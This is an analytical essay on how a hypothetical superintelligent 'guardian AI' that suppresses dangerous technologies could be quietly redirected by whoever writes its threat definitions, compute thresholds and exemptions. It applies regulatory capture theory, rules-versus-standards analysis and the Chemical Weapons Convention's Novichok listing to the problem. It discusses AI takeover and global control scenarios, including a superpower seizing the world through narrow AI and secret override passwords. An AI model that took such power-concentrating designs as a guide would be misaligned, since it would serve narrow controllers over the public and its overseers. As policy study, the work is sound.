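# Capturing a guardian AI through control of its threat definitions and exemptions

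## What a guardian AI is and who decides what it stops

A guardian AI is a proposed superintelligent system whose only job would be to stop anyone on Earth from building technologies that its rules class as too dangerous. Its supporters mostly see it as a way to delay these technologies until people know how to live safely with them. They expect engineered pathogens, molecular machines and ever more capable AI to come within reach of small groups before then. Nobody has built a guardian, so everything written about one is argument or analogy.

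Part of that argument is about whether the system would obey. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports an objection by the researchers Muehlhauser and Salamon that making a guardian safe would mean solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. Even if those problems were solved, a perfectly obedient guardian would still need a threat definition, the text or model that determines which technologies, projects or acts it must stop. Some person or institution has to write that definition, and could word it to stop rivals and exempt friends.

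### The AI Nanny and its successor

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), proposed a machine that would keep the planet under control while people work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence races past the human kind. The machine, which he called an AI Nanny, would stand roughly as far above humans as humans stand above apes. It would draw on surveillance systems across the world and command a vast force of robots. Its builders would give it these goals in advance:

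- leave its preprogrammed goals as they are;
- avoid rapid changes to its own intelligence;
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its pursuit of the other goals;
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
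- stay open to thoughtful humans who suggest that it is misreading its goals.

The work on disease and scarcity goes beyond a guardian's job in the strict sense. The guardian part is the goal about technologies, which includes no list of dangerous ones, no measurable limit and no body that decides. A technology counts as dangerous if it interferes with the Nanny's other goals. That clearly covers an engineered plague, but it might also cover a communications network that the Nanny's sensors cannot read. The Nanny would judge such cases itself, using wording its builders chose. Other people are involved only as a majority that might object and as thoughtful humans who may offer corrections, and Goertzel gives no procedure for consulting the majority or choosing the thoughtful humans.

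The 200-year limit also raises the question of who may develop the Nanny's successor. An AI smarter than the Nanny is the clearest case of a technology that could threaten its goals, and Goertzel expects the Nanny to recognise and stop any project to build one. Yet a smarter AI has to exist by year 200, so somebody must have had permission to develop it. Goertzel clearly expects research to continue, since he considers the case in which people learn to build a friendly superhuman AI after only 20 years, and advises patience for the other 180. He does not say whose research would qualify or who would certify the result. Since that project would produce the world's next ruler, permission to run it would be about the most valuable licence anyone could hold. In his 2012 journal paper on the idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also allows for a Nanny that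 holds off the Singularity for ever. That version would need no successor, but whoever worded its goals would have set them permanently.

Goertzel considered the fear that the builders might cheat by secretly installing an override that makes the Nanny obey only them. He replied that outsiders who suspected this would probably capture and torture the builders to get the password, and that an open, international, democratic process would make such cheating less likely. The threat of torture is less relevant to a builder who writes a favourable rule in public, because there is no secret to extract. An open process might help in both cases, but Goertzel also thought it conceivable that a single party would install the Nanny without asking anybody else.

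### Narrower and broader versions

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* limits both the guardian's task and its abilities. Its "AI police" would look mainly for dangerous AI research. It would consist of narrow AI, systems that excel at particular tasks such as sifting surveillance data, because a superintelligent Nanny would itself be hard to control. Turchin describes a four-step plan in which the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower gains a decisive advantage through narrow AI, uses it to take over the world, sets up global surveillance of dangerous work, and then either bans advanced AI research or advances it slowly "via some safe path". He presents this as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but does not recommend it and says it could be both dangerous and immoral.

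His police hunt for "unauthorized" AI, which implies that somebody authorises AI. The safe path is again the successor project, and this time its owner is easier to guess, presumably the superpower that won. Turchin saw part of the problem. He wrote that a system that watches every laboratory should have no blind spots, but that overcentralised systems often have one at the centre. He suggested fixing this with ubiquitous transparency or some kind of decentralised network, but didn't work out either idea. He also thought that a takeover would more likely serve nationalist or sectarian aims than AI safety, and that corrupt officials could use such a system for private profit. Turchin and colleagues later placed the AI police on a scale of designs that runs from a simple surveillance network enforcing a ban to Goertzel's superintelligence. They judged that creating a Nanny may require a world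 government.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest case for the powers a guardian AI would have, though it does not propose one. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, his general remedy is extremely effective preventive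 policing within states and strong global governance.

Bostrom says the policing should be able to suppress activities that a very large supermajority of the population disapproves of very strongly. This demanding standard is a better answer than Goertzel's to the question of who decides. But Bostrom also wants a supermajority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders", so an activity that a few very powerful organisations wish to pursue might escape suppression. His global institution may also get an exemption. He suggests that one way to keep states from using nuclear weapons is for the institution to hold its own arsenal as a buffer against anyone who tries to break out.

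Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful enough ideology or a narrow interest group could mean "game over for political progress", because its rulers might forbid experiments that would show people a better way. He therefore claims only a *pro tanto* reason for such powers, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He sketches a surveillance system that runs only with the permission of several independent parties and shows each decision-maker only the information they legitimately need. These safeguards restrict how the system is used, but they would do less to protect its list of targets if the same parties agreed on a list that suited them. In a note, Bostrom quotes Howard Morland, who wrote about the secrets of the hydrogen bomb in 1979 and complained that the power of a few designated "experts" to put topics off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as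 usual.

### Who would draw the map

All these proposals need a way to tell dangerous technologies from harmless ones, preferably before anyone has built them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes this an early priority in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. Ćirković thinks this makes invention look too random. He argues that technologies depend on one another in ways that experts can chart, as in the "tech tree" of a strategy game, so researchers should map the tree and identify the risks on each branch before anyone decides what to suppress. He suggests using the methods of technological forecasting: surveys of expert panels, analysis of patents, computer simulation, and mathematical schemes that combine rankings on several conflicting criteria, the simplest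 of which is a weighted sum.

Ćirković presents the map as a modest measure that requires no totalitarian control, and he warns that creeping surveillance could radicalise more of the people it is supposed to catch. Still, a map that marks the branches to suppress is a draft threat definition, and he does not discuss who would draw it. Somebody would have to choose the panels and set the weights in the sum. A small change in the weights could move a technology from the safe side to the dangerous side, even if every calculation were correct.

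His own comparison is with a good car mechanic, who has a mental map of what each part does and which parts tend to fail. But a mechanic normally has no stake in which part is faulty, while people who know the frontier of AI or synthetic biology well often work for organisations that hope to profit from it. A listing body (whoever writes and amends the threat definition) would need these people's knowledge, and would find it hard to get it from experts with no stake in the field.

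### The prize of controlling the filter

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok grants for the sake of argument that devastating inventions lie ahead and asks whether a world state with the powers Bostrom describes would lower the risk. Ideally, the state would act as a "filter" that bans harmful technologies until antidotes exist and bans nothing else. Tabarrok's main objection is that control of the filter would be "the ultimate prize" for anyone with interests narrower than humanity's. Small groups could use it to enrich themselves while the rest of the world bears the risk. He points to farm subsidies, which survive in almost every country because they benefit a small, politically active group. A world state could spread such costs over billions more people.

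Tabarrok adds that the state would have its own reasons to misuse the filter. It would suppress harmless inventions that might shift the balance of power and develop dangerous ones for itself, starting with the AI it needs for surveillance and the weapons it needs to stay dominant. An enforcer with these interests has a continuing motive to exempt itself.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, one reader objected that Tabarrok had exaggerated Bostrom's position, since Bostrom calls for universal surveillance only on the assumption that a particular kind of threat exists, and discusses the dangers of surveillance himself. Tabarrok conceded that his language had been "a little sloppy" but maintained that such surveillance would probably do more harm than good even if the threat were real. Another reader argued that strong policing could be temporary and confined to particular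 activities. Tabarrok answered that this works only with a reliable way of taking the powers back. A third thought that a state with immensely powerful AI would have no need to persecute dissenters, who could not threaten it. Tabarrok replied that this assumes an aligned superintelligence, and that an AI aligned with a powerful state is not necessarily aligned with humanity.

Tabarrok's evidence may not fully apply to a guardian AI, because it comes from human governments, whose officials want to keep their posts. Goertzel had already argued that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and that a machine with fixed goals need not share it. If he is right, the argument about rulers clinging to office is much weaker for a guardian, although a goal of preventing whatever threatens its other goals could produce some of the same stagnation even without ambition. The argument about the prize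 still applies, because the people competing to write the filter would be human. The evidence from farm subsidies doesn't show how often they would succeed. That is a question for theories of regulatory capture, the steering of a rule or its enforcement away from the public interest and towards a privileged party.

### Three control points

A guardian AI's behavior depends on three settings that people can change without hacking it. The threat definition determines what kinds of things count as threats. The capability threshold is the measured level above which the rule applies, such as an amount of computing power, a test score or a quantity of material. An exemption allows a named party, or anyone acting for a named purpose, to do what the definition forbids to others.

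Suppose a guardian must stop every AI training run above 10^27 operations. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and the number of arithmetic operations in it is a rough proxy for the model's capability. A rival laboratory begins a run of 1.2 × 10^27 operations, and the guardian stops it. The guardian's own builders plan a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, and any of three changes would let it go ahead.

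The listing body can narrow the definition so that some operations do not count. To bring the builders under the line, it must leave out more than 2 × 10^27 operations, about two thirds of their total. Suppose the definition counts only the main phase of training, and the builders spend 2.1 × 10^27 operations on generating training data and on later refinement. The definition then exempts the builders without naming them, because their counted total falls to 0.9 × 10^27. The rival stays over the line because it put nearly all its operations into the main phase.

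Raising the threshold, say to 4 × 10^27, is less selective, because any threshold high enough to allow the builders' run also allows the rival's smaller one. The builders' advantage therefore depends on when the change is made. If it comes after the rival has lost its run, the builders can start at once while the rival has to start over.

Alternatively, the listing body can leave the threshold where it is and license the builders' run as "safety research". Unlike a uniform threshold, a licence can treat two parties differently even when their runs are alike in every respect that the rule measures. The rival may also apply, but if the body rejects its application on the same facts, it has applied a double standard, and the outcome depended entirely on who read the applications.

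The guardian follows its rules in every version of the builders' run. It counts the operations that the definition covers, compares the total with the current threshold and honours valid licences. An inspector who compared its conduct with its rules would find nothing wrong. This is quiet redirection, which means changing whom an enforcer acts against by altering definitions, thresholds or exemptions while it continues to follow its rules correctly. Seizing a guardian means hacking it, triggering a hidden override or overpowering its operators. Its conduct then departs from its published rules, so an inspector has a chance of noticing.

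The protective goals on Goertzel's list do little to prevent this kind of capture. His Nanny should listen to people who think it is misreading its goals, but here it is reading them correctly. It should avoid actions that most people would oppose, but letting the builders proceed is an omission, and most people may well approve of stopping the rival. The Nanny is also inhibited from changing its goals. If the threat definition is part of those fixed goals, nobody can later tamper with it or repair it, and the people who first wrote it decide what the Nanny stops for up to two centuries. (Goertzel's whole reply to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch was "Oops.") If the definition is instead in a text or a trained model that the Nanny consults, a listing body can amend it for good or bad reasons.

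Updating the guardian's definitions and exemptions in good faith would involve the same three kinds of change. Some operations may add nothing to a model's danger, a threshold that suits one generation of AI may be far too low for the next, and research on the safety of powerful models may require powerful models. A change that favours the builders therefore does not by itself prove capture. To establish capture, one would also have to know whether the rival could have had the same treatment on the same grounds, and whether anyone independent of the builders had the power to refuse them.

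## Theories of regulatory capture applied to bodies that define hazards

The economists who developed the theory of regulatory capture mostly studied railways, oil refiners and airlines. They asked who obtains favourable rules from the people who write them, and how. The same question is the main one about a guardian's listing body. Each of their theories describes a way of influencing regulation. A superintelligent enforcer could prevent influence that works through the officials who apply a rule, but better enforcement would not prevent influence over the people who write it.

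### Concentrated gains and spread losses

Capture theory starts from the economist Mancur Olson's account of collective action. Its main implication, which Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, is that members of a smaller group each have a larger stake in any given issue, and so more reason to try to influence the outcome. Large groups also suffer from free riding, because each member benefits from a favourable rule whether or not they helped to win it.

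Suppose an exemption would earn five AI laboratories a total of $1 billion and impose $2 billion of extra risk on the world's eight billion people. Each laboratory gains $200 million on average and can sensibly spend much of that on lawyers and lobbyists. Each member of the public loses an average of 25 cents, which is too little to justify the time it takes to read the application. The exemption may therefore meet no organised opposition, even though it costs the world twice what it earns the laboratories.

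Regulatory capture would appear in a record of exemptions as gains for a few named parties and losses for people who do not appear in the record. A guardian AI would not change this pattern, because the unequal contest between those who gain and those who lose takes place before the listing body decides. The pattern should be weaker where the losers are also few. For example, a rival laboratory that expects to lose its training run has as much reason to hire lawyers as the guardian's builders do.

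### Regulation as a barrier to rivals

George Stigler turned this into a theory of regulation. According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than consumers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article became the standard reference on capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

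Stigler thought industries mainly want the state's power to coerce. They may seek subsidies, fixed prices or measures against substitute products, but he expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of rivals. Oil import quotas show why. They cost Americans about $5 billion a year, and he estimated the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, while the quotas let them keep the gains.

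The official reason for the oil import quotas was national defence. Stigler argued that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits of excluding foreign oil. Threat lists could be examined the same way. If a listing body restricts a technology in the name of safety, and chooses a rule that protects existing firms over an equally safe rule that doesn't, its choice is a clue to whose interests it served. For example, exempting every laboratory already above a capability threshold would keep newcomers out without restricting the most capable systems.

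Stigler also showed how competition can shape a threshold. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Road wear can't explain the difference, because a truck does the same damage however many stations it serves.

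Stigler found higher weight limits in states where farms had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. These factors together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Better roads are a legitimate reason to allow heavier trucks, although Stigler's figures for six-wheel trucks only weakly support that effect. The limits probably reflected a mixture of engineering and lobbying. A capability threshold for AI could be a similar mixture, and an observer could not work out the proportions from the number alone.

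Political influence doesn't always favour the largest firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more weight in politics than in the market. Exemptions that favour small laboratories could therefore also be a sign of influence.

A guardian would leave this channel open and probably make it more valuable. Stigler noted that some industries, such as domestic service, gain little from entry controls because nobody can enforce them. He also found that states did not license, or only partly licensed, occupations with national markets, such as engineering, and he attributed this to employers' ability to recruit elsewhere. A guardian that watched the whole planet would remove both limits. Nobody could train a forbidden model in secret or move to a country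 that allowed it, so an exemption would be worth more than a licence from an ordinary regulator.

But Stigler's claim was too sweeping. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in his article. He described the results of his own tests of which occupations obtain licensing as "not robust", and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

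### A regulator with several constituencies

Sam Peltzman's 1976 paper, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, made the theory less absolute. Laffont and Tirole describe it as a broader view in which officials arbitrate between competing interests and do not always side with business. Peltzman assumes that the regulator wants political support. A favour to producers wins some of their support but loses some from everyone else, so the regulator stops granting favours when the next one would lose as much support as it wins.

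Suppose a listing body is considering raising a compute threshold, a limit on the number of operations in a training run. The first doubling would win 10 units of support from developers and lose 3 from the public. The second would win 6 and lose 5, and the third would win 3 and lose 9. The body stops after two doublings. Its threshold is looser than the public wants and tighter than developers want, which is why capture in this theory is usually partial.

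Influence of this kind would show in the timing of changes. The threshold would move after an election, for example, or after developers started funding campaigns, even though the evidence of danger had stayed the same. The listing body might also spread exemptions over several groups instead of giving them all to one.

The public can restrain officials because officials need the support of the people they harm. That restraint might not survive the arrival of a guardian, since a listing body with permanent members and an irresistible enforcer would need much less support. The fact that capture in democracies is typically only partial is therefore weak reassurance.

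Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later observation that regulations with real benefits for health or safety may still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The costs of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform, led many smaller banks to leave the market. A guardian's safety tests could have the same effect on small laboratories, even if the listing body chose every test for good reasons.

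### An agency that can hide what it learns

In Peltzman's model, everybody has the same information. Laffont and Tirole drop that assumption in their paper, whose published version (1991) reaches much the same conclusions. A monopoly knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress, which pays its costs, does not. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one and keep the difference in costs. Congress relies on an agency that sometimes finds hard evidence of the firm's true costs. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide evidence by reporting that it found none.

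The firm benefits from concealment only when the agency has learnt that it is efficient. Its stake, Φ, is the profit that it keeps if Congress remains ignorant. It could reward the agency's silence with a bribe, but Laffont and Tirole think that hopes of a later job are more common. Friendly relations and an absence of public criticism may also help. All these favours are inefficient. To give officials something they value at $1, the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars, where λ reflects the legal risk, the officials' sense of public duty and the cost of organising the favour. The firm can therefore offer the agency at most Φ / (1 + λ). Congress can keep the agency honest if

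s₁ − s₀ ≥ Φ / (1 + λ)

where s₁ is the agency's income when it reports the evidence and s₀ is its income when it reports finding nothing. In words, the reward for reporting must at least match the firm's gain from concealment, discounted by the cost of making side-payments.

The same condition can be applied to an exemption. Suppose a laboratory asks a guardian's listing body to exempt a training run from which it expects to earn $100 million. The body's licensing office finds a test result showing that the planned model would help amateurs to make a pathogen. If the office reports the result, the body will refuse the exemption. If the office says it found nothing, the body will grant it. The laboratory's stake is therefore the full $100 million, and the reward that keeps the office honest depends on the cost of side-payments:

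| Value of the exemption | Cost of giving officials $1 of benefit | Minimum reward for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.25 (λ = 0.25) | $80 million |
| $100 million | $2 (λ = 1) | $50 million |
| $100 million | $5 (λ = 4) | $20 million |
| $10 million | $2 (λ = 1) | $5 million |

Few public bodies would pay an office $50 million for one honest report. The last row shows the alternative of making the exemption less valuable, for example by allowing only a smaller run. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress uses both methods. It rewards the agency for evidence and shrinks the firm's stake by weakening its incentives to cut costs, which makes production less efficient.

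With these precautions in place, no one pays bribes in the model, because the threat of capture has already made the rules cruder. In a guardian's exemptions, the equivalent would be small licences on standard terms that leave the office little discretion. If the listing body had taken no precautions, the sign of capture would be test results missing from the files of successful applicants.

Who has a reason to pay for the office's silence depends on what the body does when the office reports nothing. In the model, only a group that gains from Congress's ignorance can corrupt the agency. The firm's customers want high output, which requires Congress to know the truth, so they have no reason to pay for silence. The laboratory in the example gained from silence because the body grants exemptions when it sees no evidence of danger. If the body instead refused every application that lacked positive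 evidence of safety, a safe applicant would want the office to report what it found, and the applicant's rivals would have a reason to pay for silence.

Opposing groups may not keep each other in check. Laffont and Tirole add to their model a group of environmentalists who want a polluting firm to produce less. The firm produces less when Congress is uninformed, so the environmentalists and the firm both benefit from Congress's ignorance, and the firm's profit rises as the environmentalists become more powerful. This result depends heavily on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down. Still, it suggests that a dominant laboratory and campaigners against all advanced AI might both want the office to hide evidence that a newcomer's project is safe.

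A guardian could close much of this channel by testing projects itself and publishing the results, since no office could then hide them. The channel would reopen if the listing body chose the tests or received the results in private. The model also assumes that Congress wants to serve the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. A listing body that shared the laboratory's interests would not want the evidence, so rewards for reporting it would not help.

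### Borrowed knowledge and shared outlook

Firms can also mislead officials who have no wish to hide anything. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call influence over what policymakers know "information capture". Firms may set the agenda, manage the information officials see, or overload them with it. The idea of overload comes from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. Officials who get more technical material than they can absorb come to depend on the firms that supplied it, and critics with small budgets cannot check it all. Some writers call this dependence cognitive capture, because the officials may reason honestly from the material they have.

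A threat definition based on developers' submissions might use one developer's vocabulary, rely on a test that only that developer can run, or leave out hazards that no firm had chosen to study. An investigator could look for such borrowing by comparing the definition with the submissions, but a match would prove little by itself, since the firms may have given the best technical advice available.

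Overloading the listing body with submissions would matter less if a guardian read them, because no human lobby could send more than the guardian could process. Agenda-setting would be harder to prevent, because people would still decide which hazards the guardian should investigate. A listing body that relied on the guardian's advice might also simply depend on the guardian's builders instead of on industry.

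In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), the legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler influence, which he calls cultural capture. Wei and colleagues, drawing on his work, list three sources: officials may see themselves as part of the same group as the people they regulate, belong to the same networks, or defer to their status. Carpenter and Moss add that officials may not be fully aware of the influence. A panel of former researchers from leading laboratories might regard a former colleague's training run as "research" and a similar run by an unknown foreign company as "proliferation".

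Such a panel would leave a record of exemptions in which well-connected applicants did better than strangers with equally strong cases. But Carpenter and Moss expect cultural capture to weaken rules more often than it creates barriers to entry. Firms can easily agree on a message that regulation costs too much, while a new barrier would divide them into winners and losers. If so, the more likely sign of capture is a threshold that is too high for everyone.

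A better enforcer would not reduce cultural capture in the listing body and might inherit it. If the threat definition is a model trained on experts' past decisions, that model could learn their assumptions about who is trustworthy along with their knowledge of what is dangerous. The guardian would then apply those assumptions everywhere, even if nobody had written them down.

### What counts as proof

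All these traces could have innocent explanations. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars too often infer capture merely because somebody benefited. They trace the habit to Stigler, who wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll warned that regulation always redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some.

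For Carpenter and Moss, a shift in an industry's favour counts as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and the industry deliberately brought it about. They set three requirements for a claim of capture:

- a model of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards a special one;
- evidence that the special interest acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

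Someone who accused the guardian's builders of capture over their "safety research" licence would first have to say what the public interest required, for example that the listing body should license runs with similar risks on similar terms. The accuser would then have to show that the body had departed from this standard in the builders' favour. Finally, they would need evidence, such as messages or draft rules, that the builders had sought the departure and probably helped to cause it. The body's refusal to license the rival might help to show the departure, but it would not show the builders' part in it.

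The third requirement is hard to meet even for well-known cases. Stigler criticised the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, for not allowing a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation is probably the US case that comes closest to meeting their full standard, but they find proof of the industry's deliberate influence "remains elusive". They accept that their standard may miss some real cases of capture because they believe false diagnoses are currently far more common.

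Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture is reasonable for scholars who study ordinary agencies, but it may be too strict for someone designing a guardian. A mistaken accusation of capture might delay the builders, while an undetected bias in the threat definition could last as long as the guardian does. The standard also excludes unintended bias. A listing body that shared the builders' outlook could write a skewed definition without any pressure from them, and the guardian would then stop the wrong people.

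Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under "weak" capture, special interests reduce a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it completely. A guardian that prevented engineered plagues but gave its builders generous exemptions might be weakly captured, or strongly captured if the exempted work was dangerous enough. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make a rule less strict than the public interest requires. In ordinary agencies this often means lax enforcement. A guardian would not enforce its rules laxly, so firms that wanted a weaker rule would have to seek higher thresholds or wider exemptions.

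### How an honest regulator can favour established firms

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) uses a mathematical model to test Stigler's method of inference. He imagines a regulator that no firm has captured and asks whether large, established firms would still fare better. The regulator resembles the US Food and Drug Administration. It reviews new drugs and wants to protect its reputation for safety. If it approves a dangerous drug, it cannot restore that reputation by recalling the drug. Patients press it to approve drugs quickly, but waiting gives it more evidence.

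The regulator revises its estimate of a drug's danger as trial results come in. Its best policy is to approve the drug once the estimate falls to a threshold. The threshold is low at first, because a regulator that knows little has much to gain from waiting, and it rises as uncertainty shrinks.

Firms also differ in how safe their products tend to be, and the regulator learns about each firm from its earlier applications. Suppose the regulator's uncertainty about an unknown firm, measured as a variance, is 1. Under Carpenter's formula, this falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 once the firm has four approved drugs and no others under review. If the uncertainty about the new drug is also 1, the regulator starts with a total variance of 1.2 for the familiar firm and 2 for the newcomer. It will therefore tend to approve the familiar firm's drug sooner, even if the two firms are equally safe. Even a familiar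 firm with a worse-than-average safety record can get faster approval than an unknown one, if its record is not too bad and the review is fairly short.

In the model, the first drug to arrive also has an advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a satisfactory treatment stop pressing for another. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease with no treatment, and the first drug cures 60 per cent of them. A later drug that would cure 90 per cent can then help only 36,000 people, because only 40,000 are still ill. If no further drugs are on the way, the regulator gains less from approving the better drug than it gained from approving the first, so it takes longer to approve it.

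A listing body that granted exemptions for AI research could behave in the same way. It would probably know the guardian's builders better than any other applicant and could approve their projects sooner without intending to favour them. A superintelligent examiner might reduce this advantage by learning more from each project and relying less on the applicant's history. It would do less to reduce the advantage of being first, which does not depend on uncertainty about danger. Once one laboratory had permission to build the guardian's successor, the public would gain less from a second project, even a safer one.

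Carpenter's model implies ways to tell honest learning from capture. If familiarity explains the large firms' advantage, that advantage should shrink, perhaps to nothing, among firms with similar numbers of earlier applications. A firm's reputation for safety should also affect decisions. The advantage of arriving first should depend on how well consumers have organised, whereas capture theory would predict that it depends on how well producers have. Carpenter cites a 1997 study by Mary Olson, which found that the Food and Drug Administration approved drugs faster for firms with more employees and more applications. He considers this support for his model, although the effect of employee numbers could also reflect political influence.

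Both explanations may be true. When Carpenter adds political influence to the model, firms that arrive early gain a larger advantage. An investigator trying to tell the explanations apart in a guardian's record of exemptions would need the refused applications as well as the successful ones, with each applicant's history, safety results and contacts with the listing body.

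## Precise threat lists compared with open-ended danger standards

A listing body can define threats by listing what the guardian must stop, such as named pathogens or training runs above 10^27 operations. It can also describe danger in general terms, such as "any training run that could cause a catastrophe", and leave the guardian to recognise it. Lawyers call the first kind of definition a rule and the second a standard. The choice affects who can bend the definition in their own favour and whether anyone else would notice.

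### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. With a rule, lawmakers decide beforehand, for example by finding out what speed is dangerous on a road and posting a limit. With a standard such as "drive with reasonable care", a court decides after the event what the words required. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, because every driver and judge has to work out again what is reasonable.

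A rule is worth the higher cost of writing it if the law applies often enough. Suppose a rule about dangerous research costs $10 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each project, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $10,000 to apply. For 1,000 projects, each costs $11 million. For 50 projects, the standard costs $1.5 million and the rule just over $10 million. For 10,000 projects, the standard costs $101 million and the rule $20 million. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as a law intends if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act, which also favours rules.

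A superintelligent guardian would change this comparison. If it could assess any project for a dollar under either form, the standard would stay $9 million cheaper however many projects there were. The guardian could also tell laboratories in advance what it would stop, so a standard would guide them as well as a posted limit does. But because it could draft rules cheaply too, cost would no longer settle the choice. The listing body would have to decide on other grounds, mainly who would have the discretion.

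### Who would hold the discretion

When humans enforce the law, the discretion in a rule belongs to the people who draft it, while much of the discretion in a standard belongs to the officials and judges who apply it. To teach a guardian what counts as a "catastrophe", its builders might train it on examples of safe and dangerous projects, or the listing body might send it guidance on hard cases. Either way, people would still exercise the discretion, but earlier than a court does and probably with less publicity. A judge normally gives reasons, and a higher court can overrule the decision.

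If training fixes the guardian's interpretation of the definition before anyone acts, the definition is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because its content is already set. It still looks like a standard, and nobody can read the content that training gave it.

Kaplow also separates timing from detail. A rule can consist of one number or a million entries. A guardian could apply a million entries as easily as one number, but people could not follow them, and a change to one entry might be public and still go unnoticed, so a list protects against quiet redirection only while it is short enough for outsiders to check.

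Advance rulings have a drawback too, because a laboratory could submit many versions of a project until one passed, and so design around a standard much as it would design around a list. If the listing body decided who could ask for rulings, permission to ask would be a valuable favour.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that today's AI regulators start with broad principles under close oversight and move towards rules as knowledge improves. One reason is that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Another is that regulators have limited expertise, and can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed requirements. Schuett and colleagues accept that different assumptions might favour rules. The argument from limited expertise applies only weakly to a guardian AI, because it would not have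 that shortage.

### A general ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a standard with lists. It bans toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the types and amounts must fit the permitted purpose. This clause, known as the general-purpose criterion, bans chemicals by intended use rather than by name. For example, chlorine is legal for treating water but is a chemical weapon if someone intends to gas people with it.

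Although the criterion determines what is illegal, the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that largely determine where inspectors look. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that listing a chemical subjects it to declaration requirements and verification. These are strictest for Schedule 1, which contains the most toxic chemicals known to have served as weapons agents, along with the key ingredients for the last stage of making them.

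The history of the Novichok nerve agents shows how the two parts work together. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts it from the standpoint of a former official of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. Open publications had long alleged that Soviet scientists investigated nerve agents more toxic than any on the schedules. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011, but the published accounts gave conflicting structures for the molecules, nobody could verify any of them, and the schedules stayed unchanged.

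In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The same chemical killed someone in nearby Amesbury that summer. Using it as a poison was already illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but no government had a duty to declare Novichoks as Schedule 1 chemicals.

Changing the list took more than a year and a half. Several governments, including Russia's, first asked the OPCW's staff to draft an amendment, not realising that only a member state could formally propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed one in October 2018. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was involved in the attack, then proposed a package of five changes. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the joint proposal but rejected Russia's package, largely because the staff had found that one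 of the five changes did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the approval and Burundi objected to the rejection, so both proposals went to the full conference.

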